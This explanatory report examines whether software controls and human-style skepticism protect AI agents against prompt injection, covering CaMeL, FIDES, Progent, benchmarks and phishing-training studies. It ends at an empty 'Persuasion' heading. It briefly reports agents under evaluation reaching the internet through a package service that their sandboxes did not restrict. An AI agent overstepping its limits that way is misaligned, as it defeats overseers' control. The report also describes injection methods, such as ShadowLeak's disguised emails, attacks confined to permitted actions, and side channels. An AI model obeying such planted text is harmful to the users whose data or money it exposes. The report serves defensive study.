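# Do software security and social engineering defenses work together in AI agents?

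## Why is an AI agent open to both software attacks and deception?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, that acts for a user. People who try to secure agents borrow from computer security, which uses code to enforce limits such as isolated environments and restricted permissions. They also borrow habits from fraud prevention, such as doubting an unusual request, refusing it or confirming it by phone. An agent seems to need both kinds of protection because it is software with access to files, passwords and networks, and it also acts on what it reads, as an employee does. It is less clear whether the two kinds cover each other's gaps.

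An office assistant agent might read a company's incoming email and send payments. Its model only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program called the harness passes text to the model and runs the tools. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that the model can only request the use of a tool. When an invoice arrives, the harness passes its text to the model, which writes a structured request to pay a certain sum into a certain account. The harness then makes the payment with the company's credentials and returns the bank's confirmation to the model as text.

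An attacker can target either the model or the software around it. Conventional software weaknesses include a bug in the harness, a password in a readable file or a network rule that permits too much, and an attacker can exploit them without deceiving the model. An attacker can also write an email that leads the model to request the wrong payment, and the harness is then working as its programmers intended when it carries out the request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counts both prompt injection and conventional attacks on an agent's runtime as external attacks. In its guidance on trustworthy agents, it also warns that even when a model is well trained, attackers can get in through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

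### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, each about the length of a word or part of one. The office assistant's model receives a single sequence of tokens containing the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request to deal with today's invoices, and the body of each email, whoever wrote it. Prompt injection, which means any attacker-written instructions that reach the model, exploits this arrangement.

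Developers label each stretch of text in a model's input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool output less authority than the user's words. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models rely on these labels internally to tell where text comes from. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the labels and trained simple classifiers to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage had carried. Because the wording was identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then relabeled real user messages as tool output and fed them to four open models. The classifiers still rated the text 76 to 88% likely to be the user's, and never more than 20% likely to be a tool's, which suggests that the models largely treated text that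 sounded like the user as the user's, despite its label.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) was 2% among attempts in which the planted command registered least strongly as user text and 70% among those in which it registered most strongly. The four models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger models may distinguish the roles better.

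Web developers met a similar problem in the 1990s. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a careless site builds its queries by pasting a visitor's input straight into the SQL. A visitor can then type something that the database executes as a command. Parameterized queries prevent this attack, which is called SQL injection. The developer sends a query with a blank in it, and the database fixes the query's structure before the visitor's text fills the blank, so the text can only be a value. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" because of this parallel, and hoped for a model interface with separate slots for instructions and data. In an April 2023 update, he called that solution "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures.

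Natural language has no formal rules for telling instructions from data, whereas SQL's rules let a parser separate code from data, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. The same words, "Please pay this by Friday", are an instruction when the employee types them but information about what the sender wants when they appear in a supplier's email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix that may never come. On this account, a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and training it to favor instructions over data imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

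Cleanly separating instructions from data would not solve the whole problem. The office assistant would still have to use the amount, due date and account number in the email to do its job. An agent also often should follow instructions it finds while working, such as a tool's documentation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, therefore calls for both a way to separate instructions from data and a deterministic mechanism that decides when following a new instruction is safe.

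Prompt injection is direct when the instructions arrive in the user's own message, and indirect when they arrive in content the agent reads. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, instead calls an injection direct when the primary user mounts it and indirect when a third party does, often with the user as the victim. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ when an employee pastes text from an attacker's website into a request. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the indirect attack, described this case. It also named assistants that read email, hold personal data and send messages as a likely target. The office assistant is one of these, and anyone who knows the company's address can send text to its model.

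### From blunt commands to business email

Early indirect injections were crude. An attacker could add instructions to a Wikipedia article for any AI system that visited the page, and models often followed them. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models have become less vulnerable to this, and the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, which uses deception or pressure to get a target to act.

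OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that outside researchers reported to the company. It reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. It mentions an earlier meeting and lists routine HR and finance tasks, including collecting an employee's name and address. It then claims that the assistant is already authorized to submit those details to a supposed compliance system. The user had only asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for anything about a new-employee process. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time.

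Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) appears to be the first-hand account of the same attack, from the security company that found it. Radware, too, reports that the attack succeeded in roughly half of runs, and says the rate rose considerably with changes that included a note of urgency. The boundary between the mailbox and the open web failed because the agent could both read private mail and send web requests to an address the attacker chose. OpenAI has fixed the flaw, but it would be hard to write a general filter for such emails because, as OpenAI notes, spotting one amounts to spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

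A controlled comparison suggests that disguising an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), GPT-4o, now an old model, resisted all ten kinds of attack in a first round, some plainly worded and others hidden or encoded. But it leaked a secret in 40% of trials when the experimenters reworded one of the plain kinds as a routine part of the task, without changing the effect of the leak. A large public competition, however, found no advantage for disguise. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) sorted the competitors' attempts by strategy. Open demands to override the rules, instructions hidden in legitimate content, and impersonation of an authority each succeeded 3.4% of the time, over at least 50,000 attempts apiece. Competitors picked their own strategies, so these equal rates do not isolate the effect of wording as the GPT-4o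 test does, but they are a reason to doubt that plausible messages always work better than blunt ones. Even a 3.4% success rate is a concern for a company whose assistant opens every email that strangers send.

Companies already face a version of this attack aimed at employees, called business email compromise. A criminal takes over or imitates a business account and gets an employee to send money, typically by asking for a change in payment details. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in losses to it for 2025, second only to investment fraud. An AI office assistant that pays invoices is exposed to the same fraud.

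### The confused deputy

Outsiders could mislead software long before software could process English. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 essay by Hardy, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics about its own use. To store them, it had permission from the engineers to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing file. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

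Hardy argues that stricter file checks in the compiler were not the answer. The compiler could not reject every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to write to other directories. Checking for the billing file by name would not have been enough, because there were other sensitive files and there would be new ones. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user without access to the billing file would have no token for it to give the compiler, so the trick would fail at the outset.

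The office assistant has the same structure, since it pays with the company's authority but takes the payment details from a stranger's email. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because careful design around them can't remove the risk of confusion. Unlike a language model, the Tymshare compiler had no judgment to appeal to, so Hardy could only repair the permissions. A language model can sometimes recognize an odd request, which helps defenders, but attackers can also sway it with arguments. Much of what an agent is allowed to do is defined only in natural language, in its instructions and the conversation so far. As a result, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a malicious document can redirect an agent's tool calls without touching any authentication boundary.

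### Two families of defense

Software defenses are limits that code outside the model enforces, whatever the text has led the model to request. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists several that companies can adopt from existing practice. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task needs, and input validation means rejecting data that fails explicit criteria. For the office assistant, the company could keep an allowlist of suppliers' bank accounts, block payments to any other account, and have a reference monitor, a small trusted program, check each payment against policy before money moves. Information-flow control would label data by source and sensitivity and could, for example, stop payroll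 records from leaving in an email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that designers treat the model as an untrusted component throughout. These rules cannot establish whether a permitted payment is owed. A false invoice that directs money to an approved account follows a permitted path, which is a route that the rules allow and an attacker can misuse.

Human-style defenses are recognizing manipulation, refusing, and checking claims before acting. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, and describes training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Checking removes the attacker's text from the decision. IC3's *Business Email Compromise (BEC)* advises people to verify changes in account information through a second channel, and J.P. Morgan recommends a callback using contact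 details the payer already has. An assistant that followed this advice would hold a payment when a supplier's bank details changed and have someone call the number on file, never the one in the email. But the model must first notice that something needs checking, and it has to do so while processing the same stream of tokens that carries the deception.

### What it would mean for them to compose

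Security engineers say that defenses compose when they work well together. This can mean at least three things: each defense stops what the other misses (coverage), one defense missing an attack does not change the chance that the other misses it (statistical independence), or adding one defense does not weaken the other (non-interference).

Some arithmetic helps to keep coverage and independence apart. Suppose that the software rules let through 10% of harmful requests, and that the model's skepticism, tested on the same requests, also lets through 10%. What matters is the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through:

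joint miss rate = (share the rules miss) × (share of those that skepticism also misses)

With complete coverage, the second defense catches every request the first misses, so nothing gets past both. If the defenses are independent, the second misses 10% of the requests the first misses, and 1% of all requests get past both. If both miss exactly the same requests, the second defense adds nothing, and 10% still get past both. Complete coverage and independence are therefore different properties, and a pair of defenses can't have both unless one of them is perfect on its own.

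Multiplying the two defenses' miss rates gives the share of attacks that get past both only if the defenses fail independently, which has to be measured. NIST cautions that models used to detect attacks may have failures correlated with those of the models they monitor. Multiplying is even riskier against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defense and adjusts the attack to it, because that attacker searches for requests that both layers miss instead of sending a random sample.

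Non-interference requires the 10% figures to stay the same once the defenses share a system, and they may not. An accounts clerk who trusts the payment software to catch fraud may read invoices less carefully. Hardy noticed a similar problem in operating systems, where some that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms "suffered more from the combined disadvantages than benefitted from the combined advantages." The same could happen with the office assistant. If the company gives it a phone line to make its own verification calls, it can check suspicious invoices, but an attacker who deceives it can use the phone line too.

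## What do software defenses still guarantee once the agent has been deceived?

Suppose a stranger's email has fully deceived the office assistant's model, which now makes well-formed requests for whatever the attacker wants. A software defense still helps if its decisions do not depend on whether the model has been deceived. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and asks designers to treat the model as a possible attacker of the security code itself, just as an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program.

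### Principles from the 1970s

The main ideas behind these defenses are about fifty years old. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor and set three conditions for it: it must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a longer list of design principles in 1975. Narisetty and colleagues apply four of them to agents: least privilege, complete mediation (every access is checked), fail-safe defaults (the system refuses anything that no rule permits) and economy of mechanism (the protection code is simple enough to inspect). Code built on these principles will refuse a forbidden request no matter how often a deceived model repeats it.

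In 1977 Kenneth Biba added a rule about integrity, meaning how far data can be trusted not to have been corrupted. A program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and no program may change anything above its own level. Once the office assistant opens a stranger's email, it has only a stranger's authority and cannot order a payment, and this protection doesn't depend on detecting whether the email is malicious.

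*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes a strict version of this rule, in which the harness permanently withdraws every tool an injection could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content. The paper proves, using a program that checks each logical step, that this stops injections that each trigger one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance, however the model responds to them. The guarantee does not cover a model that decides when to obey by inspecting a secret or the monitor's replies, tools whose replies depend on the call, or a planner that the attacker can influence.

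This rule would make the office assistant nearly useless, because it could not pay or answer anyone after reading the morning's email. Much recent work on software defenses is aimed at keeping the guarantee while letting the agent do more.

### One malicious email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that fits the office assistant. A user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions to send a message from the user's mailbox to an outside address. We assume that the model obeys these instructions.

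Input validation provides almost no protection here. The harness can reject an email that is malformed or too large, but this one is ordinary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that valid input can still carry hostile instructions. Validation mainly protects the software that parses the email.

A sandbox would keep the deceived agent from reading files outside its own folder or interfering with other programs, which would matter if the attacker wanted passwords stored on the computer. But the attacker wants a message from the mailbox, which the agent can reach through the email tool it needs for its job, so the message can leak without a breach of the sandbox.

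Network limits have a similar gap. An allowlist of servers would stop the agent from connecting to the attacker's website, the kind of route ShadowLeak used. In this case, though, the agent connects only to the company's mail server, which delivers the message. An agent can also get around network rules through other approved services. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages. Some model-level safeguards were off, and there was no outside attacker. The sandboxes restricted the agents' direct connections but not the requests that the package service made on their behalf.

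How much least privilege helps depends on how narrow the permissions are. If the user had asked only for a summary on screen, the company could withhold the email tool, and the attack would fail. But this user wants the summary sent, so the agent needs some permission to send email. A general permission lets the attack through, while permission to email only the manager stops it. The reference monitor, the code that enforces the narrower rule, checks the model's request and blocks it because no rule permits the outside address. Any other tool the agent could use to send text out of the company needs a rule as well.

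Information-flow control can stop the outgoing email in two ways. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity policy that treats the attacker's email as untrusted. Once its text has entered the model's context, the harness blocks any consequential request from that context. Under their confidentiality policy, the harness checks the recipients against the list of people who may read the data and blocks the email because the outside address is not on it.

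But the integrity policy also blocks the honest summary, because the model has to read the attacker's email to summarize it. Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in March 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops an idea that Willison had proposed in 2023, of dividing the work between a model that has tools but never reads untrusted text and a model that reads the text but has no tools. With the project summary, it works roughly as follows:

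1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the project emails, has them summarized, looks up the manager's address and sends the summary there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line. It stores the emails in variables, and the planning model never reads them.
3. When a step requires understanding text, the interpreter passes the variable to the other model, which has no tools. The attacker's email can deceive this model, but all the model can do is return a bad summary.
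4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and its permitted readers. A value made from other values inherits their tags, so the summary carries the tags of all the emails behind it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the arguments against a policy. The manager's address came from the company directory, so it can serve as a recipient.

The attacker's instruction to forward a message has no effect, because the program contains no code that forwards messages and an email cannot add any.

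*CapLite* (2026) points out that if the plan is fixed but data carries no provenance tags, an injection can still choose the arguments of the planned calls. Suppose the office assistant plans to read an emailed invoice and pay the account it names. An attacker can leave that plan intact and supply the account number. With provenance tags, a policy can refuse any account number that came from an email.

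The usual test for these systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data that the tools return. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the 2025 results, CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

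### FIDES: labels and hidden variables

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last. Every piece of data carries one label for integrity and one for confidentiality. When the system combines two pieces of data, it also combines their labels:

readers of the result = (readers of *x*) ∩ (readers of *y*)

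possible writers of the result = (writers of *x*) ∪ (writers of *y*)

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. Combining data can only shrink the set of permitted readers and enlarge the set of people who might have tampered with the result.

When a tool returns data less trustworthy than what the model has read so far, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated model without tools read it and put the answer in a new variable. In the running example, the model asks for the emails, has the isolated model summarize them, and asks to send the variable containing the summary to the manager. It chooses the tool and the recipient without reading anything untrusted.

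Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what an email contains. FIDES can then restrict the isolated model's answer to a narrow form, such as yes or no. A policy may allow the main model to read a yes-or-no answer derived from an untrusted email, since one bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. An ordinary agent let 152 injections succeed. FIDES with its policy checks off let 21 succeed, because the model could still choose to open a variable and read the attacker's text. With the checks on, the benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers discounted them on inspection and reported none. Their reasons for discounting such cases included that the policy permitted the action or that the attack had changed only text. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy.

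The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work. When nobody was attacking, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, while FIDES with checks completed 50%. Completion fell from 75% to 59% on office tasks, from 70% to 41% on travel, from 99% to 53% on banking and from 93% to 48% on Slack. An ordinary agent with the same checks but no hidden variables averaged 42%, so the variables recovered about eight points. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over that agent grew to 16 points, which suggests that some of the loss occurred because GPT-4o used the variables poorly.

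### Progent: permissions that only shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and blocks every call that no rule permits. This is simpler than tracking where data came from. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else.

In a worked example of Progent, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the policy-writing model proposes also allowing the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a further update restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The deceived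 agent tries to do so, but no rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary.

The weak point is the model that updates the rules, because it reads the same hostile text as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an update may loosen the rules when a tool returns an injection. To control this, Progent passes each proposed update to a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* permits, Progent automatically accepts a new policy *P*′ only when

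*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy permits nothing the old one did not. Any other update counts as an expansion and needs approval, which a person or a preset rule can give. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, however thoroughly the attacker has deceived either model.

In a revised version of the paper, from November 2025 or later, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o. In this test, the researchers automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user. Attack success was 2.5% when they froze the first policy and zero with careful human review of the policies. Only 6% of updates needed approval. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival system, reports 2.2% attack success for Progent on the same benchmark, also with GPT-4o.

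Progent also reduced successful attacks on models that were already hard to deceive. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. If the attacks that succeeded with Progent would also have succeeded without it, the rules missed about 7% of the attacks that deceived the model, compared with 2.5% for GPT-4o. These numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion, but they are a reason not to assume that the rules stop the same share of attacks for every model.

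CaMeL and FIDES can refuse an account number because it came from an email. Progent can only compare the number with its rules, so if the rules don't restrict the account number, the attacker can supply their own. But Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, while a company that wants CaMeL has to rebuild the agent.

### Tests by other researchers

Later studies tested whether these results held on harder tasks and against attackers who adapt. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, so a defense can score well just by holding the agent to its first plan. *DRIFT* tested CaMeL on six tasks that require replanning, and CaMeL completed none. Li and colleagues built 60 new tasks that all require replanning and include helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that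 asks the user to log in. CaMeL and Progent both lost much of their usefulness on these tasks, CaMeL because it depends on its initial plan and Progent because accurate permissions are harder to write for a larger set of tools. Li and colleagues concluded that none of the nine defenses they compared on GPT-4o was ready for real use.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite an injection over six rounds, with only each version's success rate as feedback. The resulting attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, a classifier that screens tool results for injections, blocked all of the benchmark's standard attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Progent let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it also reduced ordinary task success the most on four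 of the five models. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an injection cannot defeat a system that tracks information flow, as long as the system's policies are correct.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published a smaller test of Progent itself. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and the same model wrote Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, paired each task with every attack goal, and ran the study three times. They used the benchmark's standard attack and one they wrote by hand, which presents the harmful action as a routine, authorized step to get the policy-writing model to widen the permissions. The table gives the averages, with task success meaning that the agent completed the user's task while under attack.

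| Environment | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent, adaptive attack | Task success, undefended | Task success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office (workspace) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but this may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the mild wording meant for the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The office tasks don't show whether Progent improves security, because the small model ignored the injections there even without a defense. Task success fell sharply, and the protected agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A stronger policy-writing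 model might set the permissions more accurately. The study included only one hand-made attack, and no attack that reaches its goal using only tools the rules already permit.

The two adaptive tests suggest that rules outside the model are much harder to bypass through wording alone than a filter that looks for suspicious text. Neither test included an attacker who knew the exact rules and searched for harmful actions they allowed.

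### What the rules let through

A tool call can satisfy every rule and still serve the attacker. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking an agent into preferring the attacker's product among several valid ones. They removed two AgentDojo attacks of this sort, which steer the agent toward a particular hotel, arguing that anyone who controls the hotel's information could mislead a human reader just as easily. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a test of permissions, but the 1.0% figure therefore excludes a kind of deception that human-style defenses would have to catch, and real attackers have often used permitted actions.

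None of the three systems guarantees that what the agent tells its user is true. In the summary example, the attacker's email could persuade the isolated model to return an empty summary, and Costa and colleagues note that sending it would still satisfy the basic policy. CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent such harm, and Progent checks only tool calls. A misleading summary can do as much damage as a bad tool call if someone acts on it. If the office assistant falsely reports that a supplier has changed banks, an employee may make the payment by hand, which rules on the agent's tools can't prevent.

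Information-flow control also depends on correct labels. Designers usually treat the user's own message as trusted, which is a mistake when the user has pasted in text from an attacker's website. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with no label as trusted, the opposite of a fail-safe default. To test FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, which has no labels, Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets. A company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know in advance where attackers will put their text.

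Cautious labeling can make labels less useful. A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet say reliably which inputs shaped which parts of its output, so the safe course is to give the output the labels of all the inputs. After a few steps everything is both secret and untrusted, and the labels no longer help to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Costa and colleagues mention that a document could be upgraded to trusted once an injection classifier has passed it, but they warn against diluting the guarantee. An attacker who fooled the classifier would then get the trusted label too.

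Secrets can leak through side channels, where an attacker infers a secret from the agent's behavior without receiving a copy of it. Suppose an agent posts a public notice only when a confidential sales figure is above a certain level. Anyone who knows this rule and sees the notice can infer that the figure is above that level. FIDES guarantees that secret data does not flow directly to anywhere the attacker can read it, but an attacker who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from it. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee but rejected it as too restrictive, because the agent could hardly do anything visible to outsiders after reading a secret. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system, one of which relied on errors that the attacker triggers.

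The hardest tasks are those in which untrusted content is supposed to determine the action. A user might ask an agent to read an email and, if it proposes a meeting, add the meeting to the calendar. FIDES can reduce the email's influence on the plan to a yes or no, and have the isolated model extract the date and guests for the calendar tool. The sender still decides whether a meeting appears and what details it contains. Most people would accept that for a calendar, but not for a payment. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to block.

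Ma and colleagues grouped AgentDojo's tasks by what the user leaves open and measured how often attacks succeeded in each group. On an undefended agent, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content choose the action, such as by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. It succeeded 63.9% and 43.3% of the time in the two groups where the user named the action. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. But on many of the open-ended tasks, it did so by allowing only tools that read data, so the agent was safe partly because it could not do what the user had asked. CaMeL can instead ask the user to approve the action, but the attacker can then try to deceive the user.

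### From a policy in words to a rule in code

Even a perfect reference monitor enforces only the rules written for it, and people don't usually state their wishes in the terms those rules use. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The right policy is easy to describe. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. But the agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot easily distinguish posting this comment from deleting the project.

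One remedy is to enforce the rule at a point where the software can recognize the action. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the messages the browser sends to the website. Whatever the agent clicks, a new comment on issue 745 has to leave the browser as a particular kind of message, so a rule can specify that kind. The website's developers have to explain what their messages mean for this to work. The approach also leaves open how the policy should change when the developer using the agent next asks for a summary of the issue. Clearing the agent's memory and starting again is safe but discards its earlier work. If the page's text is still in memory when new permissions are written, it could influence them.

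Some policies cannot be expressed exactly in code at any level. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives the example of a rule against sharing sensitive data, because what counts as "sensitive" depends on the situation. Systems that turn such rules into formal policies typically have a language model do the translation and do not verify the result. Ideally, the formal policy would agree with the written rule on every decision the agent could face, but any automatic check of that agreement can be wrong because ordinary language is ambiguous.

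Progent's solver has the same limit, because it can prove that a new policy permits no more than the old one but not that the old one matched what the user wanted.

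## How well do skepticism and verification work when the target is a model?

Software rules can stop the office assistant from paying an unknown account, but they can't establish whether a supplier has really changed banks, so someone has to judge the claim. Companies had this problem with human clerks before they had agents, and they usually handle it with a procedure that doesn't depend on the clerk's ability to spot a lie.

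### Callbacks and phishing training

In a verification callback, a clerk who gets a request to change a supplier's bank details calls the number already on file. An impostor controls everything in the email, including the sender's name, the tone and the phone number in the signature, but not the number on file. The real supplier answers the call and denies sending the email. The clerk doesn't need to notice anything odd, so a more convincing forgery doesn't help the impostor.

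A callback can still fail if the attacker has taken over the supplier's phone line or has an accomplice who answers it. The clerk may also pay even though the supplier didn't pick up, or may never call at all. Even a successful call only shows that the supplier sent the request, and a genuine supplier can send an invoice for work it never did. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates the question of who is asking from the questions of what evidence supports the claim and whether the recipient has permission to act on it.

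Many companies also try to make employees better at spotting deception, usually by sending them simulated phishing emails with links that lead to a training page. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) analyzed eight months of this at UC San Diego Health, which had randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of four kinds of training or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and how recently employees had taken their annual security course made no measurable difference. The choice of email mattered far more. Some emails fooled 1 to 2% of recipients, and others fooled about 30%. Over the whole study, more than 56% of employees clicked at least once.

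The effect was weak partly because people barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than 24% of users completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. An earlier study by Lain and colleagues, covering 14,000 employees over 15 months, found no benefit from training and some evidence of harm. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up, suggested that the training might make people overconfident. According to Ho and colleagues' summary of the follow-up, trained employees did slightly better than before, but no better than colleagues who received only emails warning them of consequences. The main benefit may therefore come from being reminded that phishing exists.

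These studies measured clicks on links. Changing a supplier's bank details is a slower decision, so the results may not apply to invoice fraud. But they are still a good reason for a company to require a callback for every change of account, even when no clerk finds the request suspicious.

### Are models like scam victims?

In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that a drive-through worker would refuse to give a customer the contents of the cash drawer because people judge requests in context. They consider what they see and hear, who is asking and what is appropriate in their job, and weigh these against each other. Instinct makes them especially careful about actions they can't undo. Experience teaches them whom to trust, and employers give them procedures to follow and managers to consult.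 They also pause and reconsider when something feels wrong, which Schneier calls an interruption reflex.

A model receives all of this context as text, and Schneier argues that it loses the distinctions between the layers of context. Developers also train models to give answers and please users, so a model will make a decision where a worker would ask the boss. Schneier considers the overconfidence a training choice and the lack of a reflex to pause and reconsider an engineering deficiency, so developers could presumably fix both. He thinks resistance to prompt injection requires more fundamental advances. In the meantime, he would train a drive-through agent narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager.

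Schneier concludes that current models are far more gullible than people, but one of his own examples shows how badly people's defenses can fail. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. The managers knew their jobs and had good reason to pause, but over a long call he changed what they thought the situation required.

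The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* rejects OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which nobody has fully solved either. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw, because models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. The article argues that the comparison wrongly shifts responsibility to users, since companies can educate people but only developers can repair a model.

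This objection is partly right. A clerk who opens a supplier's email doesn't mistake its text for the clerk's own instructions, while the relabeling experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model may. But a model that always identified the email's text correctly could still accept false claims in it. A false claim that a supplier has changed banks can deceive a clerk or a model without any confusion over who wrote it. The Decoder's contrast between trainable people and flawed models is also weaker than it looks, since phishing training changes people's behavior so little. A model's resistance to injected instructions and its judgment of false claims therefore need separate tests.

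### Persuasion

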